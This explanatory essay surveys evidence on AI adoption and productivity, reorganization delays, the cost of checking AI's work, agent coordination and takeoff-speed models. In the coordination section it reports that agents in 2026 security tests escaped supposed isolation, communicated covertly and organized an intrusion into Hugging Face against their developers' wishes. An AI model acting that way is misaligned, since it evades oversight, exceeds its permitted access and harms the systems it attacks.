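Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. According to TechInformed, the Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while an Atlanta Fed survey found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Part of the difference is that the second figure counts workers, and large firms employ far more people and are more likely to use AI. The results also depend on how the questions are worded and how much use a respondent thinks is worth mentioning.

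Few firms use AI intensively. Carollo and colleagues cite surveys in which only about 10 percent of workers used AI daily at work. Firms tend to limit it to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and use it relatively little in research and development.

TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) summarizes a survey in which about 70 percent of firms used AI, but 80 percent reported that it had not affected their productivity by early 2026. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, near the middle of economists' forecasts and about a quarter of Anthropic's.

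A later survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), was more positive. Executives at US firms reported productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, although the paper describes AI use at these firms as widespread but shallow. The measured gains were also smaller than the ones executives perceived, possibly because new products take time to bring in revenue or because the executives were too optimistic. A Brookings review of research on AI and jobs warns that executives who face constant questions about AI have an incentive to give it too much credit.

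Baslandze and colleagues also found that firms' gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that is right, a forecast that multiplies exposed tasks by cost savings measures only a minor part of those gains.

### Early losses in American factories

If AI requires costly reorganization, firms should lose productivity at first, and those that started early should recover first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on US manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys for 2017 and 2021 and matched the answers to records of tens of thousands of businesses. The manufacturers mostly used AI to make predictions from factory data, for example to spot defects in pictures of finished products.

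At first, factories that used more AI were less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, even after adjusting for many other differences between factories. This is surprising because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and one would expect the firms with the most to gain to adopt it first.

McElheran and colleagues also estimated a loss of about 44 percent for factories that would not have adopted AI if they had lacked AI skills. They do not consider this typical, because it leaves out digitally advanced factories that would have adopted AI anyway. A loss that large would threaten most businesses, so the direction of the estimate is more believable than its size.

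The factories were also changing how they worked, holding more unfinished goods, buying more industrial robots and employing fewer people. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses were mostly real rather than a result of the J-curve's measurement error.

Older factories accounted for much of the loss, and about half of their decline in total factor productivity (TFP) was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well for them. Many American factories had learned to keep inventories small and let workers deal with problems as they arose. AI instead helps managers forecast demand and produce for stock. The older factories seem to have given up good practices before they had better ones, whereas workers at MacroMed in the 1990s kept habits that no longer suited the machines.

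The early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent higher employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent.

These later gains were measured only among businesses that survived. If the adopters with the worst losses closed, the measured gain is larger than the average across all adopters. The data end in 2022, and McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each factory adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the losses last or how large the eventual gain is.

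Looking at factories one at a time can also attribute the gain to the wrong site. In companies that used AI at some sites, the sites without it had an estimated 40 percent higher labour productivity. The size of this estimate also calls for caution, because the method was similar to the one that gave the 44 percent loss. But the effect is plausible, since a company might well use AI at one factory to plan production for all of them.

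Of the evidence on AI so far, this study best fits the slow-reorganization account. Early losses followed by growth would be hard to explain if AI only saved a little time on each task. But the study covers an earlier generation of AI in one sector, and an office worker can start using a chatbot without the reorganization a factory needs.

### A randomized trial of reorganization

None of these studies assigned reorganization at random, so better managers could explain some of the results. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment that comes much closer to testing reorganization itself. The participants were 515 fast-growing startups from around the world, all of which received access to leading AI models, usage credits, and technical training.

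Kim and colleagues then gave a randomly chosen group of the startups case studies of companies that had built their workflows, teams and business models around AI. The other startups attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that this design kept access and technical skill the same in both groups and changed only how widely the startups looked for ways to use AI.

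| Outcome | Startups shown the case studies, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| AI use cases found | 44% more, mainly in product development and strategy |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

One startup in the trial, a field-services company, had needed a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and people to collect payments. It rebuilt these jobs as a series of connected AI modules. Another startup used AI to classify work, check its compliance with the rules and price bids. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the ten-week programme.

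Both groups would have had the same exposure score, because they had the same tools and their businesses did not differ systematically. The difference came from knowing where to use AI. Kim and colleagues call working this out the mapping problem and consider it a major bottleneck. The table also suggests that a count of tasks might be a poor measure of AI's effect, since revenue rose far more than the number of tasks completed.

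The typical startup probably gained much less revenue than the average suggests, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Suppose that nine out of ten startups earn $1,000 with or without the case studies, while the tenth earns $10,000 without them and $27,100 with them. Average revenue would be 1.9 times as high with the case studies, even though nine out of ten startups gained nothing. The actual pattern was less extreme than this example.

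Revenue can also grow at the expense of competitors, so the figure overstates what the whole economy would gain if every firm saw the same case studies. The lower demand for outside capital also leaves out the investment that someone else still has to make in data centres. A startup that uses AI over the internet doesn't buy the chips it depends on, and here the programme supplied credits for using them.

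Even with these limits, the trial gives the best causal evidence that firms gain more from AI when they look for ways to reorganize. It also suggests that reorganization need not be slow, at least for a startup with few established routines. An insurer with 2,000 employees and a thirty-year-old claims system would have much more to undo. Together with McElheran and colleagues' results for young factories, the trial suggests that new firms may account for much of the gain, as new stores did in American retailing.

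### Data centres and national productivity

Spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone benefits from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the US economy would have differed without this spending. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, which do not count towards US GDP. In the model, the spending on data centres and equipment raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

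The boom in share prices has roughly doubled that effect, because shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Carollo and colleagues estimate that only about half of data-centre spending goes to imports, which would leave American producers with about twice the share that Furman assumes.

Furman's simulation leaves out any gain from using AI, so the result would be the same if the new data centres stood idle. Citing these figures to support a task-based forecast confuses the cost of supplying AI with the benefit of using it. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, drew a similar distinction in November 2026. He said that the buildout was adding to demand and inflation now and that productivity gains might come later, but he did not say when (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible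 'in the future'*).

AI companies' own sales contribute separately from the productivity gains of their users. Carollo and colleagues note that these companies now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. In the 1990s, much of the productivity surge came from computer makers. If AI companies play a similar role, a forecaster who looks only at users' tasks will miss an important part of the gain.

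There is little national evidence of gains among AI users. Furman believes a small increase has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economists found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although they found gains of about 30 percent in two uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

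A spending boom can also make productivity look better than it is. Firms temporarily get more out of the same staff and machines, which raises ordinary TFP figures. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan cite figures that correct for this, in which TFP growth since 2023 is only 0.05 percentage points a year above its ten-year average. That is less than the 0.25 points in the rough calculation based on Danish time savings, but three years is too short to distinguish between the two.

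Output statistics may miss some of the gains from AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do the same work and charges half as much, its revenue falls, and statisticians may record part of that drop as lower output unless they adjust correctly for the lower price.

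### Have exposure scores predicted anything?

If exposure scores identify where AI raises productivity, productivity growth should have accelerated most in highly exposed industries. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by exposure and found that productivity grew faster in the more exposed ones, such as information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so productivity was already growing faster in the highly exposed industries before generative AI arrived. Their faster growth is weaker evidence of an effect from AI than a widening gap would be.

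The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts, looked for AI's effects in its industry data. In the main model of *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs that industries needed. The results were less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

The scores have had mixed success at predicting job growth. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared Anthropic's measure of observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. The older scores by Eloundou and colleagues did not correlate with the projections. This is a weak test because it compares one forecast with another, and Massenkoff and McCrory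 note that past government projections did little better than extending earlier trends.

They also found that unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had risen slightly since ChatGPT's release relative to workers with no exposure, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have revealed a white-collar recession but not a modest loss of jobs. In other research that Brookings reviews, unemployment rose less in highly exposed occupations than in others.

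Young workers are the main exception. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports that these young workers' employment was 19 percent below that of their peers. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable decline. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern in survey data. Young people's rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though that result is barely statistically significant.

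A plausible explanation is that beginners do more of the simple, standardized tasks that AI handles well, while older colleagues know the firm and its customers from experience. Carollo and colleagues report that the effect has come mainly from less hiring, with few large layoffs.

The timing is harder to explain, because job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, according to two papers in the Brookings review. Rising interest rates fit the dates better, according to one of the papers. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. For instance, technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic. The payroll data allow finer comparisons than public surveys, but no comparison of occupations can remove every such difference.

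Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that a weak job market was at least partly responsible. In American industry data, the Bureau of Economic Analysis even associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers.

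A faster change in the mix of occupations would be a broader sign of reorganization. Brookings reports that the mix has changed at about the same pace since ChatGPT's release as it did after the arrival of commercial computing in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This could mean that AI is having little effect or that it is too early to tell, since computers showed the same pattern in 1987, eight years before productivity growth picked up. The comparison also leaves out changes within occupations, where the Danish researchers found most of the new tasks.

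If AI caused the gap for young workers, exposure scores correctly identified some of the jobs where employers would hire fewer beginners. That would support using the scores to identify which work AI affects, but it would not show how much productivity has risen. A firm may stop hiring junior staff because AI already does their work, or because managers expect that it soon will. In the second case, the firm saves on salaries but may not produce any more per worker.

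## Choosing how fast reorganization will happen

Four years of data on AI at work don't show how long firms will take to reorganize, so a forecaster has to assume a timetable. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, spread evenly over the years:

| Years until the full gain | Added growth per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| 40 | 0.35% | 3.6% |

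Doubling the number of years a gain takes to arrive lowers the annual rate about as much as halving the gain. Anthropic's researchers estimated the savings for each task but simply assumed that the gain would take ten years.

The gain is also unlikely to be spread evenly over time, because firms usually adopt technologies slowly at first. If firms achieved 10 percent of the gain in the first decade of a forty-year timetable, AI would add only 0.15 percent a year in that decade.

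### Reasons to expect a short delay

Many factories had to wait for the electric grid before they could buy cheap power, but offices can get AI over networks they already have. Firms that don't want to send their data to an AI company can often run a model themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models.

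AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost 8 cents next year and less than a cent the year after. The price of electricity fell far more slowly in the century up to 1973. The cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

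*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of how fast prices fall, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. All of these declines are steep, but a benchmark score is only a rough stand-in for useful work.

The price of the technology is also a small part of the cost of reorganization. In the late 1990s, the average enterprise-system project cost about $21 million, and it would still have cost about $17 million if the hardware and software had been free.

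Cheap AI would shorten the delay much more if it could do the rest of the project. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can write software that connects two databases, draft new procedures and test them on past cases. If agents had done half of the implementation and deployment work at negligible cost, the same project would have cost about $12 million. Firms are unlikely to run short of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper-bound estimate of nearly 2 billion that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. But departments must also agree on any redesign, and more agents may not help with that.

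New firms can skip much of this reorganization because they have no old process to replace, which may be why young factories and startups have done well with AI. But they still need time to win customers. If they took 2 percentage points of an industry's sales from established firms every year, they would need 25 years to reach half the market. Established firms might reorganize sooner once they saw this happening.

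### Replacing a whole job

These arguments all assume that firms have to redesign their work around AI. If AI could do a whole job, firms might not need to. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the debate depends on whether AI will match the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. Where AI falls short, developers can pay people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings.

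Firms currently have to rearrange jobs because AI can do some tasks and people must do the others. An AI that could do everything a remote claims clerk does could use the clerk's accounts, attend the same meetings and report to the same manager. The insurer could replace clerks one at a time as they resigned, instead of undertaking a long reorganization.

Such predictions have a poor record so far. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, Prospect magazine reported that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. However, the clinic's models did only parts of a radiologist's job, so the case doesn't show what a hospital would do with an AI that could do all of it.

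Replacing workers quickly would also bring only part of the gain, as the motors at Taftville did when they turned the old shafts. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would save on wages, but it would still process every receipt unless it switched to policies that pay a fixed sum. A forecaster who expects AI to replace whole jobs should therefore expect labour savings sooner, but has less reason to expect earlier gains from new processes and products.

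### Reasons to expect a long delay

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they stressed in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

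Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and then companies turn it into products. Next, people and firms decide whether to use those products, and their use gradually spreads through society, often along with changes in laws, norms and the way firms work. Exposure scores mostly describe what the first two stages make possible, but the economic gains come from the later ones.

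Safety concerns slow these later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

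Developers also learn more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. The AI system AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on public roads had to be safe. Regulators add further requirements, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but much of what people know about it isn't written down. For example, a claims clerk may know which airline's delay records are unreliable. An AI may have to learn such things separately at each firm, and privacy rules can prevent it from using what it learned at one firm to help another.

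Managers may have their own reasons to delay reorganization. A manager whose status depends on the size of a department gains little by proposing a process that needs half as many people. The manager gets the blame if the new process fails, while the company gets the savings if it works. Competition weakens these incentives, but slowly in industries where customers rarely switch suppliers.

The argument for decades of delay relies heavily on Paul David's account of electrification, but electrification is a weaker precedent given the later finding that factories near cheap power changed within about ten years. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, suggests the transition could take even longer than decades, perhaps a century, partly because society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions.

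Narayanan has since qualified the argument, which the 2025 essay said would hold however much AI research sped up. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example from self-improving AI, but still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study such bottlenecks. They still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do.

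### The cost of checking

A spreadsheet may contain bad data, but it does the arithmetic correctly. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, because someone has to check work that can be wrong and still look convincing. Frey calls this the verification tax. The real saving is the time AI saves on a draft minus the time people spend checking it.

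Whoever checks AI's work also needs much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations, and the opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did. Mistakes by AI agents can do more harm, since an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone checks what it is doing.

Checking also limits how much falling AI prices can reduce the cost of a task. Suppose AI drafts a letter for $1, and a paralegal paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes checking it. The letter costs $7.67. If the AI became free, the letter would still cost $6.67.

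Frey's evidence fits this account. In the experiment that Acemoglu used, AI sped up call-centre workers, whose standardized answers are easy to check. In another trial, experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones.

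Frey thinks broad gains will have to wait for audit trails, professional standards, insurance and court rules, none of which change as quickly as AI models. A federal judge in Texas, for instance, already requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any text drafted by AI. Firms could make the problem worse by hiring fewer juniors, who would otherwise become the experts able to check AI's work.

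Checking AI's work is a serious bottleneck, but it can shrink. Firms don't check every letter an experienced employee writes, and they may start checking only a sample of AI's letters once they know how often it makes mistakes. Programmers can check code with automatic tests. The need for checking is therefore a good reason to assume a longer delay in law and medicine, but a weaker one for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot.

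### When AI agents work together

Part of the delay may come from AI still being bad at coordination, the ability to work well with others. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish coordination from competence, or skill at tasks such as coding. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, broadly means AI that can match people across many kinds of work.) They argue that the economy could change drastically once AI agents coordinate well enough, an ability that most benchmarks don't measure.

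Their full paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), explains why an AI can beat most individuals and still lose to a firm. In a simple example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so a coder or writer working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8, while a balanced team has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat either one working alone but lose to the team.

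Output per worker also depends on the size of the firm. In the example,

output per worker = competence × *e*^(1.75*m* ÷ (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *m* is the number of workers and *c* is how well they coordinate on average. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *c* is below 1, the last term is the cost of working together, which keeps rising, so output per worker peaks when *m* = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1. For a team with a competence of 5, the formula gives:

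| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, as for the coders and writers | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Above the threshold of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over. People might never reach this threshold, because their attention is limited and their goals differ, but copies of one AI model could in principle share all their information and pursue the same goal.

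Crossing the threshold affects productivity less than it affects firm size. With coordination of 1.04, once the benefits of dividing up the work have levelled off, a firm ten times as large produces only about 10 percent more per worker. Doubling output per worker would require a firm about 33 million times as large. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, so the exact numbers mean little. But the calculation shows that AI could greatly change which firms survive well before it makes the economy much richer.

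Job losses can also come gradually or all at once in the model. When AI gets better at the tasks themselves, a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists little by little. When coordination improves instead, the specialists are unaffected until it reaches a level of about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens well below the threshold of 1, so a long period with little change would not rule out sudden job losses.

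Agents seem to coordinate poorly at present. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, though models have improved since. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

A more ambiguous case comes from cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and organized an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by 700 agents. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents weren't doing what their developers had asked. But the incident also suggests that agents can sometimes organize on a large scale.

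The model contains no dates, and Imas and colleagues call its results scenarios rather than forecasts. The example also leaves out liability and regulation, which could protect some human firms. The example still gives forecasters a reason to watch whether a team of agents gets more done as it grows.

### Any use and deep use

Adoption figures can make reorganization look nearly finished or barely begun. Nicholas Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, a Fortune article featuring an adviser at the investment firm KKR, reports that almost 90 percent of companies use AI but just 6 percent see results, and blames the way companies organize themselves. Surveys cited earlier show the same gap:

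| Group | Any use | Deeper use or results |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% used generative AI | AI use took up 0.5–3.5% of work hours |
| US workers, surveys from different dates | 41% used generative AI for work | About 10% used AI daily at work |
| Firms in a survey, early 2026 | About 70% used AI | At most 20% reported an effect on productivity |
| Companies in Gordon's article, October 2026 | Almost 90% used AI | 6% saw results |

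The first row comes from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. A forecaster who took the 40 percent as AI's share of working time would overstate that share at least elevenfold, because it is estimated at 0.5 to 3.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, which is within that range, although it measures something slightly different.

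Even daily use of generative AI doesn't show that a firm has reorganized, since an employee can use a chatbot every day to write the same reports as before. Generative AI has spread quickly, reaching 40 percent of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent within three. But computers were expensive and chatbots can be free, so trying a chatbot is a much smaller commitment. Stewart reports that near-daily use of generative AI has also more than doubled.

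### What should change the timetable

A forecaster can start with a range of ten to forty years and adjust it as evidence comes in:

| What to observe | Shorten the delay if | Lengthen the delay if |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | AI's share of working hours rises quickly | More people try AI but hours of use hardly change |
| Checking | Firms check only a sample of AI's work, and insurers cover its errors | Courts and regulators require a person to certify every result |
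| Cost of redesign | Firms spend less on consultants, data and training for each project | Only the price of AI falls |
| New firms | Startups that rely on AI take many customers from large firms | They stay small, or large firms buy them and change little |
| Teams of agents | Larger teams get more done per agent | Each added agent contributes less |
| Remote jobs | Employers fill vacancies with AI without changing the jobs around them | AI still needs a person for part of each job |

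Pay could provide an early warning, because Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the size of firms. In the worked example, specialists' pay falls by 30 percent once AI matches the average person, although everyone keeps their job. The Danish studies have found no effect on earnings so far. Rapid replacement of whole jobs would be much easier to see. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

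Forecasters should also use different delays for different kinds of work. Suppose half of the 15 percent gain comes from work where errors do little harm, and firms achieve it in ten years. The other half comes from fields such as medicine and law and takes forty years. AI would then add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade and less than 0.2 points over the next thirty years. A forecaster who used the average delay of 25 years for everything would predict about 0.6 points a year, which is too low for the first decade and more than three times the correct figure for the next fifteen years.

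## Carrying the forecast over to takeoff speed

An extra 0.9 percentage points of growth a year would be far from a takeoff. People who predict a takeoff usually model how quickly the share of tasks AI can do will rise, rather than holding that share fixed and adding up the savings. They also account for AI speeding up its own development.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely and the thinking parts of physical jobs.

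Davidson models takeoff as a distance to cover and a speed of covering it. The distance is the increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it) that developers need to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, with a plausible range from 10 to 100 million. The speed depends on how fast companies increase spending on training, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms.

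| Version of the model | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model of investment, no help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI doing a growing share of the work | 5 |
| 10,000 runs with varied inputs | Median 3, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 and a tenth above 12.5 |

If AI can help with chip design and AI research, the fuller model's predicted takeoff time falls from 12 years to 5. Much of the predicted speed therefore comes from the small set of tasks that workers in those two fields do.

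Davidson's definition of "readily" accounts for reorganization. AI can readily do a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. An insurer with a thirty-year-old claims system might need three years to connect AI to it, in which case the clerks' tasks don't count yet, however well AI does them in a test.

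Davidson points out that if fitting AI into part of a job is difficult, AI may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it can readily do any of it. The 20 percent mark then comes later and closer to the 100 percent mark, so difficult reorganization shortens the measured takeoff.

The definition also covers only what organizations could do, and the model leaves out the delay before they do it. Davidson separates the takeoff in AI's capabilities from the takeoff in its impact, which will probably be slower. In the median simulation, the world economy is doubling every 2.4 years two years before full automation. Davidson considers such growth rates too high because the model omits these delays. After adjusting for these and other omissions, Davidson kept the median takeoff at 3 years but put a one-in-ten chance on a takeoff of more than 20 years.

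Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later model of the same kind. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change the assumptions and see the effect on growth.

*GATE* does include one kind of delay. Expanding the stock of factories and machines quickly costs more than expanding it slowly:

total cost = *I* + *aI*² ÷ 2*K*

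where *I* is the capital added in a year, *K* is the existing stock and *a* sets how steeply the cost rises. If *a* is 2, adding 5 percent to the stock costs 5.25 percent of its value, while doubling it within a year costs 200 percent. There is no similar charge for redesigning a workflow. The list of tasks also stays fixed, and total factor productivity is constant, so the model has no place for a gain like the travel insurer's fixed-sum policy. Growth comes from adding "digital workers" to the tasks people already do.

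### Weak links across the economy

Both models need an assumption about how much the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. A bottleneck can limit a whole economy in the same way it limits one worker, as when software is cheap but nurses and electricians are scarce. Economists describe the strength of a bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When the elasticity is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for the lack of another.

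The case of 0.5 is the easiest to work out. If all tasks are equally important and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people and machines get done, then

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ *Y*ᵢ)

At first every *Y*ᵢ is 1, so output is 1. Suppose AI then does half of the tasks without limit, while workers do the other half as before. For the unlimited tasks, 1 ÷ *Y*ᵢ falls to zero, so the average across all tasks falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If AI does 90 percent of tasks without limit, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold, but no further, because workers still do the remaining tasks at the same rate.

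Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If *s* is the share of costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This assumes that workers stay in their tasks. If workers whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1 ÷ (1 − σ), which is equivalent to the formula Davidson uses. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half of tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so output doubles a second time.

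| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 2× | 1× | 10× |
| 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's baseline | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.67, Davidson's best guess | 4× | 8× | 100× | 1,000× |

The same exposure score of half of all tasks could mean output a third higher or eight times as high. Errors in scoring tasks are small by comparison. The multiples are upper limits, because they assume unlimited AI and ignore the machines and buildings that the extra output would need. Davidson's lower limit for the last row assumes that AI only matches what people produced on each task, and at half of tasks it gives a doubling of output.

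*GATE* offers users the same two extremes for workers. Its default lets everyone move freely, which its documentation calls a relatively aggressive assumption, and the alternative ties each worker to one task for life. Real workers fall between the two, and they can move more freely over longer periods. A programmer can't become an electrician in a month, but over twenty years young people can choose to train as electricians instead of programmers. An economy may therefore start near the "workers stay" columns and move towards the others.

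Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on research about how easily machines replace workers, which mostly finds values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these values are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, since the estimates include cases where a machine took over a task. They also look at the share of income that firms pay for computing. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheap. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

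That is good evidence for complements, but it comes from a period when firms mostly kept the same kinds of tasks. In the formula, a task that a firm no longer needs has the same effect as one that AI does without limit, because neither limits output. When the bank replaced the signature check with a card and a code, it removed a weak link that no machine could yet handle. A forecaster who counts only the tasks AI can do will miss the weak links that firms remove by reorganizing. Reorganization can also add links, such as checking AI's work.

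Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by defining tasks broadly. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. New methods then appear as higher productivity on an old task. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but anyone using the model has to know in advance how much better the new methods will be.

### How slowly the last tasks give way

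With their baseline elasticity, Jones and Tonetti find that even unlimited productivity in some tasks would bring small gains. In software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, it would raise output by less than 1 percent. In all cognitive tasks, which they take to be a third of the economy, it would raise output by less than a fifth. Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive.

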